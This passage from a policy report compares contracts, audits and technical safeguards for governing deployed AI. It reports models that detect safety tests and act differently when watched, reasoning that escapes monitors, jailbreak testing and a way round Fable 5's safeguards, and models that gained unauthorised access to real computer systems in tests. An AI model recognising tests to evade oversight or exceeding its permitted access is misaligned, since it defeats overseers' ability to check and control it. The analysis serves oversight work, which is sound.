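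| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Six staff, employee-like | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redactions; restrictions on what employees say |
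| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, test results and monitoring records from that run | Redactions and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and past records | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

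The OpenAI arrangements fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but considers Goodfire's part closer to contract work than an assessment.

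Apollo's terms show how a restriction can affect what an audit reveals. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule is reasonable, because the engineer may be mistaken. But if the engineer is not on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, which may discourage someone with bad news from talking to Apollo at all.

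Evaluators at both companies can disclose that a restriction affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the deal. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce cannot publish them, even though the Hugging Face break-in came from internal work.

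METR soon had to use its right to disclose redactions at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it said that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public therefore learned that METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold, but could not check much of the reasoning.

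Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The terms Anthropic published a month later do not give METR the standing of a regulator. Removing the evaluators would embarrass Anthropic, which gives them some protection. The hospital's strong clause would protect the hospital better, since it could ask a court to enforce the clause.

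### Auditing the developer and auditing the operator

To discover that a hospital is turning away uninsured patients, an auditor would have to compare the hospital's ratings with its insurance checks and talk to the clerks at the front desk. None of the five evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI would reveal this.

An audit of an operator examines which decisions people use the system for, whether they have time to question it, and what happens when they question it. VA inspectors did this kind of audit when they reviewed the department's chatbots.

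People can easily overestimate what an audit of a developer covers. METR's November assessment was about how fast AI is accelerating AI research, and Apollo is looking for models that scheme against their developers. A hospital's board might hear that independent evaluators work inside the developer and conclude that the triage assistant is safe, even though neither evaluation covers how it handles chest pain.

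### Secrets, patients and classified work

Companies have good reason to limit what auditors see. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves, and *Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

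Such precautions make it easier to give auditors access, but they don't determine what the public may read. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That aim is legitimate, but outsiders can't tell whether each redaction served it. Their best check is that METR saw the evidence and can object publicly.

An auditor may not be able to look at customer data at all, as in Microsoft's review of the Israeli defence ministry. The integrator's logs raise the same problem because they contain records of patients from dozens of other hospitals. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having software analyse it and release only the results. For example, the integrator could run the auditor's query on its logs and return only the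 number of under-rated cases by age and sex. The auditor would have to trust the integrator to run the query honestly, but could check part of the answer by comparing one hospital's figures with that hospital's own records.

Classified use is harder still to audit, because an auditor needs a security clearance from the government being audited and can publish little afterwards. Even an auditor with complete access to Anthropic would have learned nothing about how Maven used Claude, because Anthropic could not see that itself.

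### Models that suspect a test

Even an auditor with full access may see unusual behaviour if the model recognises the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

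Suppose an auditor gives an agent 1,000 chances to copy files it should leave alone, and it never does. If the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, its true rate of copying is very probably below 0.3 per cent. But if it suspects a test in 960 of the runs and behaves well for that reason, the auditor can learn about ordinary use only from the other 40. Forty runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of about 7 per cent.

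This is a pessimistic reading of AISI's figure. A model that considers whether it is in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is, and may behave the same either way. Auditors can read the chain of thought for signs of suspicion, although a model may notice a test without writing that down. They can also make tests more realistic, since inconsistent data or odd responses from software tools can reveal a test. Records of real use avoid the problem to the extent that the model does not know anyone will read them. Evaluators therefore have good reason to want these records, but they are also the ones customers most want to keep private.

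The triage assistant should be easier to test than an agent. It receives one patient's symptoms at a time, so an old case sent through the hospital's normal account looks just like a new patient. The integrator is more likely than the model to detect a test. If 500 cases of chest pain arrive within an hour, the integrator could realize that the hospital is testing the system and route the cases to a better model. The hospital can lower that risk by spreading its test cases over several weeks of ordinary traffic.

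## Do audits change what companies do?

An audit that finds the chest-pain error helps the hospital's patients only if somebody corrects the error. The best evidence on whether audits make organisations behave better comes from two field experiments outside AI, in which researchers randomly assigned different kinds of audit.

### Polluting factories and village roads

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants have to submit environmental audits by private auditors. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose a client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this system for about half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central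 fund. Technical staff then re-measured a sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the reduction came mostly from the dirtiest ones. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the state regulator could penalise or close them.

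The researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking of auditors together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the effect of threatening an audit in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Each village normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit, but some learned in advance that an audit was certain. Engineers later estimated what each road should have cost, given the labour and materials used. Olken counted the gap between that estimate and the cost in the village's accounts as missing money.

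Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, enough to make the audits cost-effective, but roughly a fifth of the spending still went missing. Village officials also gave more of the construction jobs to relatives, which auditors were less likely to penalise. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this kind of shift towards what nobody measures.

Olken also tried involving more villagers in monitoring. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, probably because labourers know whether they were paid but cannot easily tell how much gravel lies under a road. Similarly, nurses would notice if the triage assistant crashed, but not if it under-rated a quarter of older women with chest pain.

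### Which features carry over to AI

Someone other than the integrator could choose and pay the triage assistant's auditor, much as in Gujarat. Gujarat's rechecks of auditors' work are harder to copy. Technical staff there could return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but a second auditor who tests the assistant a month later may be testing a different model. The first auditor can then blame the change of model for any difference in results.

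Suppose an auditor gains $20,000 in repeat business by writing a lenient report. If a second team rechecks one report in five and always recognises a false one, a penalty of just over $100,000 makes false reports unprofitable on average. But if the integrator has replaced the model in half of the rechecked cases and nobody kept a copy, the chance of catching a false report falls to one in ten, and the penalty has to double.

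A duty to keep every audited version, with its standing instructions and settings, would solve much of this problem. It might make AI easier to recheck than pollution, since auditors can rerun last month's test on a stored model but can't go back and measure last month's smoke. If only the developer holds the model, the integrator cannot store it, so the developer would have to agree to keep it available.

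Both experiments also had something definite to measure and a government that could act on the result. Gujarat sets legal limits for pollutants. There is no comparable legal limit on how often a triage assistant may underestimate the urgency of chest pain in women, so the hospital has to write one into its contract or argue about it afterwards. A factory can also pollute less while an auditor is on site, but it cannot do so for just one smoke sample in a thousand. A model that recognises test cases might behave better on only those cases.

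The experiments therefore support a fairly narrow claim about AI, that independent audits can change conduct when the auditor has a reason to be honest, somebody can recheck the findings and a bad finding has consequences. New York City made AI audits compulsory without ensuring most of these conditions.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the main test so far of compulsory AI audits. Employers that use automated tools to help choose people for jobs or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city can fine employers that do not comply.

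The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 20 per cent divided by 30 per cent, or 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low one. It relies instead on publicity and existing discrimination law. The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so they would have missed two of the three kinds of discrimination that Derek Mobley alleged against Workday.

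Few employers posted audit reports or notices to candidates in the law's first months. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law, since an employer might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so the law applies only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A company whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can conclude that it does not need an audit, and it does not have to register that conclusion or explain it to anyone.

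Employers with the worst tools have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. Suppose private tests give one company a ratio of 0.6 and another a ratio of 0.95. Publishing the results would give rejected applicants evidence to use in court against the first company, but would bring the second some good publicity. If both companies follow their interests, only the second will publish. Published audits will then make hiring tools look fairer than they are, even if every auditor is honest. VA had similar discretion over its chatbots, although there is no sign that it used this to hide anything.

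An active regulator could limit this discretion by asking employers how they use their tools. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement up to June of that year. City officials had found one possible breach among 32 companies, but state auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. Complaints are a poor way to find breaches of this law because applicants often do not know that software screened them.

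The 17 cases are only potential breaches, and the state auditors, like the students, had some difficulty telling whether a missing report was unlawful. Still, a difference of 17 to 1 is too large for borderline cases to explain. In Olken's terms, the city required audits but left the chance of detection near the bottom of the range.

The city agreed to most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, and DLA Piper warned employers to expect stricter enforcement. It is unclear how much has changed. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the December audit as a leading development for employers, alongside new Illinois rules on AI in employment. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

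The law's record shows that a legal duty can produce few audits when employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and the city rarely checks. Counting reports on websites cannot show whether employers that commissioned an audit then improved their tools.

### Who pays the auditor?

New York employers choose and pay their own bias auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in frontier AI, where auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may come to favour those companies, consciously or not. They compare this with the "rubber stamping" that they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A mixture of donations and payments from AI companies currently funds most assessments of frontier AI.

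Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of money. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies, but they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. (Two of the authors work for an AI insurer.) The drawbacks below come mainly from the payers' incentives.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Quick to arrange, and needs no new law | The auditor may lose the client by reporting bad news |
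| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They have little reason to look for harm that never leads to a claim |
| A fund run by a regulator | The company cannot drop a strict auditor | Needs legislation and officials who can judge the work; a fixed fee may attract cheap auditors |
| Business customers | They can ask about the uses that matter to them | Each would rather let another customer pay; patients still have no say |
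| An industry levy | Spreads the cost, so that a small charge could pay for many audits | The largest companies may control the body that spends it |
| Donors | The auditor needs no fee from the company | Donors choose the subjects and may stop giving; the company still controls access |

A shared fund looks affordable for the triage assistant. If 50 hospitals use the assistant and an audit of each new version costs $100,000, each hospital would pay $2,000 per version. But a hospital has little reason to pay if it expects the other 49 to pay anyway, which is a reason to make the charge compulsory.

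Random assignment, the other half of the Gujarat reform, would be harder to arrange for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated that in January 2026 only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. A lottery might therefore send specialists in deceptive models to assess biological risks. It would also spread developers' secrets among more organisations. Auditing hiring tools and triage assistants requires less specialised knowledge, so regulators could more easily try random assignment there first.

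Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards that would help no matter who pays the auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Staff would wait for a set period before moving between an AI company and an auditor. A separate body could inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Of these safeguards, the last is the most similar to the rechecking in Gujarat.

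An honest finding may change nothing if the customer badly wants the product. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, relies partly on assessors that cloud companies hire. ProPublica investigated FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's GCC High, a set of cloud services for sensitive government data. In late 2024, after years of concern about the product's security, the government's own evaluators concluded that they could not vouch for it. FedRAMP authorised it anyway, with what ProPublica called a "buyer beware" notice to agencies (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*).

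ProPublica's account gives good reason to worry about the paid assessors, but it does not show that their fees led to the authorisation. The government's evaluators, who did not work for Microsoft, raised the alarm. Changing who paid the assessors would not have made FedRAMP willing to refuse authorisation.

### METR and Anthropic's research threshold

METR does not take payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report. Evaluations are voluntary, so METR also depends on developers agreeing to the next one. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may lead evaluators to soften their conclusions even when no fee is involved.

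METR's published record with Anthropic gives some reassurance that an evaluator can criticise a company openly and keep working with it. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report drew on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much deeper access in August. Another team at METR reviewed a different part of the August report while Anthropic still had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed only minor wording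 and some details of method. None of this can show whether an evaluator privately decided against raising a point.

The November dispute concerned the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if AI helps produce in one year the progress that would have taken two years at the earlier pace, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR, which had read the private version of the August report, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

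Anthropic and METR disagreed less than this may suggest. Brinsa recounts that even in private, Anthropic considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR mainly objected that the public wording hid how close the call was.

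METR's estimate of the pace in October was also about two, but the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. In the benchmark-based part of its analysis, a different assumption about task difficulty could move the result anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. Two honest evaluators could therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, whereas an inspector in Gujarat could measure a pollutant and compare it with the limit.

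Anthropic changed its public position within days of METR's report. In its October 26 prospectus for a planned public share sale, it had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. In an amendment on November 2, it acknowledged that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had determined the threshold was met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

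Anthropic had made most of the admission three days before METR published its report, so the timing doesn't show that METR forced it. METR may still have influenced Anthropic, because an audit can change a company's mind while the report is still a draft. METR's staff had been examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its researchers since mid-August. Anthropic also reviewed the text for redactions, so it very probably knew METR's conclusions before the public did.

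There are other plausible causes. A company selling shares can be sued over a misleading prospectus, so its lawyers have a strong reason to disclose a threshold it is about to cross. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), notes that the documents Anthropic released with two earlier models had already put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 and about 1.7. In September, Anthropic's chief executive had also named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern.

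In Gujarat, the plants that kept the old system showed what would have happened without the reform. No similar comparison can show what Anthropic would have done that autumn without METR. The next best evidence would be internal records of when and why Anthropic's staff revised their estimates, but these are not public.

METR more clearly changed what outsiders know. After its report appeared, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Readers could not have made that argument with much confidence from the August report. They still cannot check Anthropic's reasons for its own determination, which rests on forecasts, because Anthropic had METR leave out material that included forecasts for future models.

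An announcement is also a much weaker result than a fall in pollution. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and promised further reports. Zinner explains that the company's policy already contained plans for this situation. Anthropic would record all critical AI development work and use AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It would also test its models' alignment more systematically. In the policy, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them alone.

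On December 2 Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current, so meeting the threshold had not yet led it to rewrite the policy, though it may have changed its practices under it. The METR staff who now work inside the company could check whether the new records exist and whether anyone acts on them.

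## How do contracts and audits compare with technical safeguards?

Technical safeguards are features of a system or its hosting that prevent, limit or record certain uses. Examples are the records that Anthropic plans to keep of its AI development work and the AI that would search them. Unlike a contract or an audit, a safeguard can act without anyone watching. But it reacts only to what its designers built it to detect, and somebody always has the power to switch it off.

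### What happens to a request

Suppose the integrator builds its triage assistant on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic offers only as a hosted service. Most other safeguards depend on this hosting, because a customer with its own copy of the model could run it without those safeguards.

Hosting also lets the developer decide who can use what. Under tiered access, the developer checks who its customers are and gives more freedom to those it trusts. Security teams can apply to a verification programme if the filters on Anthropic's Opus models keep blocking their defensive work, and life scientists have a similar programme with looser rules on biology. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic is also starting to use "account trust signals" to refine what it blocks, so two customers may get different responses to the same question.

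The request then goes through filters. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that these filters check every request to the Fable models for offensive hacking, much of professional biology, a few AI development tasks and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. They also check everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so a toxicology report in a patient's file could in principle trigger one even if the nurse typed nothing unusual. A flagged request usually goes to a weaker model, currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for hacking, but an attempt to extract the reasoning gets no answer. Filters can also stop an answer halfway through. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its filters triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average.

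Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. A trained refusal needs no extra software and is copied along with the model's weights. The developer has to retrain the model to change a refusal, but can rewrite and retrain a filter within weeks.

Agents also need limits on their permissions. An agent that books follow-up appointments needs access to the hospital's calendar but not to its prescribing system. Without that access, it cannot change a dose, even if someone persuades it to try. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, recommends this principle of "least privilege" for agents as for any other user. Investigators need logs, and developers use them to improve their filters, but logs prevent nothing by themselves.

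These safeguards can create new problems for the hospital. Anthropic's own apps switch to a weaker model automatically by default and notify the user. An integrator using Anthropic's programming interface has to set up the switch itself. Until it does, a blocked request returns the code that normally means success, along with a reason for stopping. Software that checks only for error codes might show the nurse an empty box. If the integrator sets up the switch, some ratings may come from Opus 5 instead.

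### Side by side

Safeguards differ from one another almost as much as they differ from contracts and audits.

| Control | When it acts | What it can recognise | Who can switch it off | Who can verify it | Does it survive a change of host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Mostly after a breach, though the threat may deter one | Purposes, if somebody has evidence of them | The parties, by amending or ignoring it | The parties, as far as they can see each other's conduct | Only if the new host accepts it |
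| Audit | Usually after the event; before release if somebody requires it | Whatever the auditor's access covers | Whoever grants the access | A second auditor | No, somebody has to test again |
| Trained refusal | Before the answer | Forbidden subjects, from the text | Developer; anyone who holds the weights | Anyone who can send test requests | Yes |
| Filter | Before or during the answer | Patterns in the text | Whoever runs it | Developer; others partly, by testing | Only if the new host runs it |
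| Identity check | Before access | Who holds the account | Whoever opens accounts | Developer or host | No, the new host has to repeat it |
| Permission limit | Before the action | Which file or tool an agent tries to use | The system's administrators | Operator or integrator | Only if somebody sets it up again |
| Logging | After the event | Whatever the software records | Whoever runs the system | Anyone with another record to compare | Old logs may stay behind |
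| Hosted-only deployment | Before use | Nothing by itself | Developer, by releasing the weights | Developer and host | Yes, until somebody gets a copy |

Customers can test a filter only from outside, and a good result may mean little. A filter can withstand every general attack anyone has tried and still miss a particular one. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works against the safeguards in general. Amazon's researchers then found the narrower way around the safeguards that led to the government's order.

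Safeguards can also hinder audits. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June. The model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers withheld confidential prompts because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

Users could not at first see some of the safeguards against distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers). After developers complained, Anthropic apologised and made the switch to Opus visible, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, an article on the minor site VPN Central that relays a report in The Verge. The triage integrator's product could also hide the switch from nurses. The hospital could then discover it only from the integrator's logs. An auditor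 might need a contract term that grants an account with the filters off.

### Ten million requests

Suppose customers send a developer 10 million requests in a week, and 100 of them are misuse. The developer's filter catches 95 per cent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the legitimate requests.

The filter flags 95 of the 100 misuses. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,900 requests, or about 10,000. So only 95 of the roughly 10,095 flags, or 0.94 per cent, identify misuse. Legitimate requests outnumber misuse by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces far more flags than the misuse does.

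Real filters have a similar problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic tested on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, from December 2025, without affecting users. A first check that used little compute sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a second check, and the full system would have refused 0.05 per cent of all traffic. At those rates, 10 million requests would lead to about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of those requests were misuse, at least 98 per cent of the refusals would be false alarms, even if the system caught every misuse.

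The technology had improved a good deal by then. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The later system increased computation by 3.5 per cent.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. If the developer sends each flagged request to a weaker model, about 10,000 users get a slightly worse answer, which most of them can probably tolerate. If it closes an account for each flag, it may lose thousands of honest customers in a week.

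But leaving the accounts open is also risky. If each attempt at misuse has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, someone who can try 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and an attacker who learns from failures would do better. If the developer closed the account at the first flag, the chance would be 5 per cent. The developer therefore needs someone to identify the 95 guilty accounts, so that it can close them quickly and leave the others alone.

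If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, 10,095 flags take about 840 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. If the developer employs three reviewers, they can read about 1,440 flags a week, and if they pick them at random they will find 13 or 14 of the 95 misuses. The filter still flags 95 per cent of misuse, but the developer acts on less than 15 per cent of it.

A second automatic check would reduce the reviewers' work. If it cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms but also wrongly cleared 10 of the real cases, the reviewers would have 185 flags to read, 85 of them real, which would take about 15 hours. However, 15 misuses would go undetected instead of five.

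### Who reads the flags?

The reviewers need the text of a request, and the contract determines whether anyone keeps it. Some of Anthropic's customers had contracts under which it kept nothing. According to TechCentral.ie, the 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 overrode those terms, partly because Anthropic needed the data to refine its classifiers. In effect, a technical safeguard changed the contracts. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the enterprise safeguards Anthropic announced in September are supposed to give customers protection equivalent to zero retention while still letting it police misuse. Customers have good reason to ask how, since reviewers can't check a request they can't read.

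Contracts also determine which company's staff review flags. On Amazon's Bedrock, the right to review moved from Anthropic to Amazon between Fable 5 and its successor, so the same kind of flag could have gone to reviewers with different training and instructions.

The reviewer also needs the authority to act. Suppose a developer's reviewer sees a clear attempt at misuse through the triage integrator's account at three in the morning. The developer can suspend the whole account, which takes the assistant away from dozens of emergency departments, or it can email the integrator and wait. A better contract would require the integrator to give each hospital its own identifier and keep someone on call who can suspend one hospital within an hour. With the same filter, the developer could then stop the misuse without disconnecting the other hospitals.

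Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a preset limit so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A contract could set a similar trigger for AI, such as suspending any user with three confirmed misuses in a day. The paper also argues that a power to stop something is unproven until someone has used or tested it. A hospital and its integrator could test their power to stop an AI system at a quiet time, such as a Sunday.

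Anthropic charges customers for requests that Fable's biology filter blocks before any answer appears, but not for those that its hacking filter blocks at that stage. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that the biology filter is among those with the fewest false alarms. Those reasons are sensible, but a doctor whose harmless question triggers the biology filter still has to pay for it.

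### Same words, different purpose

Biology shows why even good filters are unlikely to make usage policies unnecessary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The researchers who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon could send the same request word for word, so even a better classifier could not tell them apart from the text.

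Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its staff then rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. The reduction came from plainly harmless questions, such as what a blood test means. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 was still of little use to professional biologists.

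To allow the vaccine researcher's request, Anthropic needs information that the request doesn't contain, such as who employs the researcher and for what work. Its verification programmes are meant to provide this. They combine a safeguard with something much more like a contract, in which an identified customer gets looser filters and has more to lose by breaking the rules.

Filters have the same difficulty with the uses that caused the disputes described earlier. OpenAI argues that running and updating its own classifiers will let it verify that the US military respects its limits on surveillance and weapons. A classifier could probably recognise a request to trace people through their phone locations, but it would be much harder to detect whether the people were Americans, whether a court had approved the search, or what the analyst intended to do with the result. In the case of the hospital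 that turns away uninsured patients, nothing in the request reveals the problem.

Clear contract terms do not make filters unnecessary either. A contract can explicitly forbid mass surveillance or the denial of emergency care, and it can cover purposes that no software could detect. But the hospital turned away about 240 people before its contract had any effect, and Microsoft learned from a newspaper what its customer was storing. A term that forbids helping to build a biological weapon would be an even worse substitute for a filter, because nobody could repair the harm afterwards and the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter the culprit.

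Designers can sometimes replace a rule about purpose with a restriction that software can enforce. The integrator cannot detect why a hospital wants a rating, but it can build the assistant so that ratings appear only on the nurse's screen and never reach the front desk's insurance software. Clerks could still ask the nurse for the ratings or copy them by hand, but this would take more time and involve more people, any of whom might report it.

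### Who can switch a safeguard off?

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can leave out the filters and may also be able to train away its refusals. With a hosted model, the protection can depend on which host the customer chose. Anthropic's August biology update reached its own apps and platform first, so customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were left longer with a filter that blocked too much. If the update had closed a gap, the gap would have stayed open longer for those customers.

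Developers also switch safeguards off, sometimes for good reasons. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model can hack learns little if a filter blocks every attempt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such tests on Claude models without their cybersecurity safeguards. Another company had misconfigured the test environment, so the models could reach the internet, and in three incidents they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its own tests, and later found a fourth, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

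With the filters off, another company's network settings were the main barrier between the models and other people's computers. Anthropic called the incidents a failure of operational security as well as a problem with how its models behave, and has since developed practices for outside evaluators. Those practices would be easier to enforce as contract terms. An agreement that lets an evaluator remove a safeguard should state what will replace it, who checks the replacement before the test begins, and who monitors the test.

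### How reliable is monitoring?

The 95 per cent in the filter example was measured on one filter and one model, and the next model may be harder to monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes growing concern at Anthropic and elsewhere that monitors that read a model's answers and written reasoning may catch less as models improve, because more of the reasoning happens inside the model without appearing in words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

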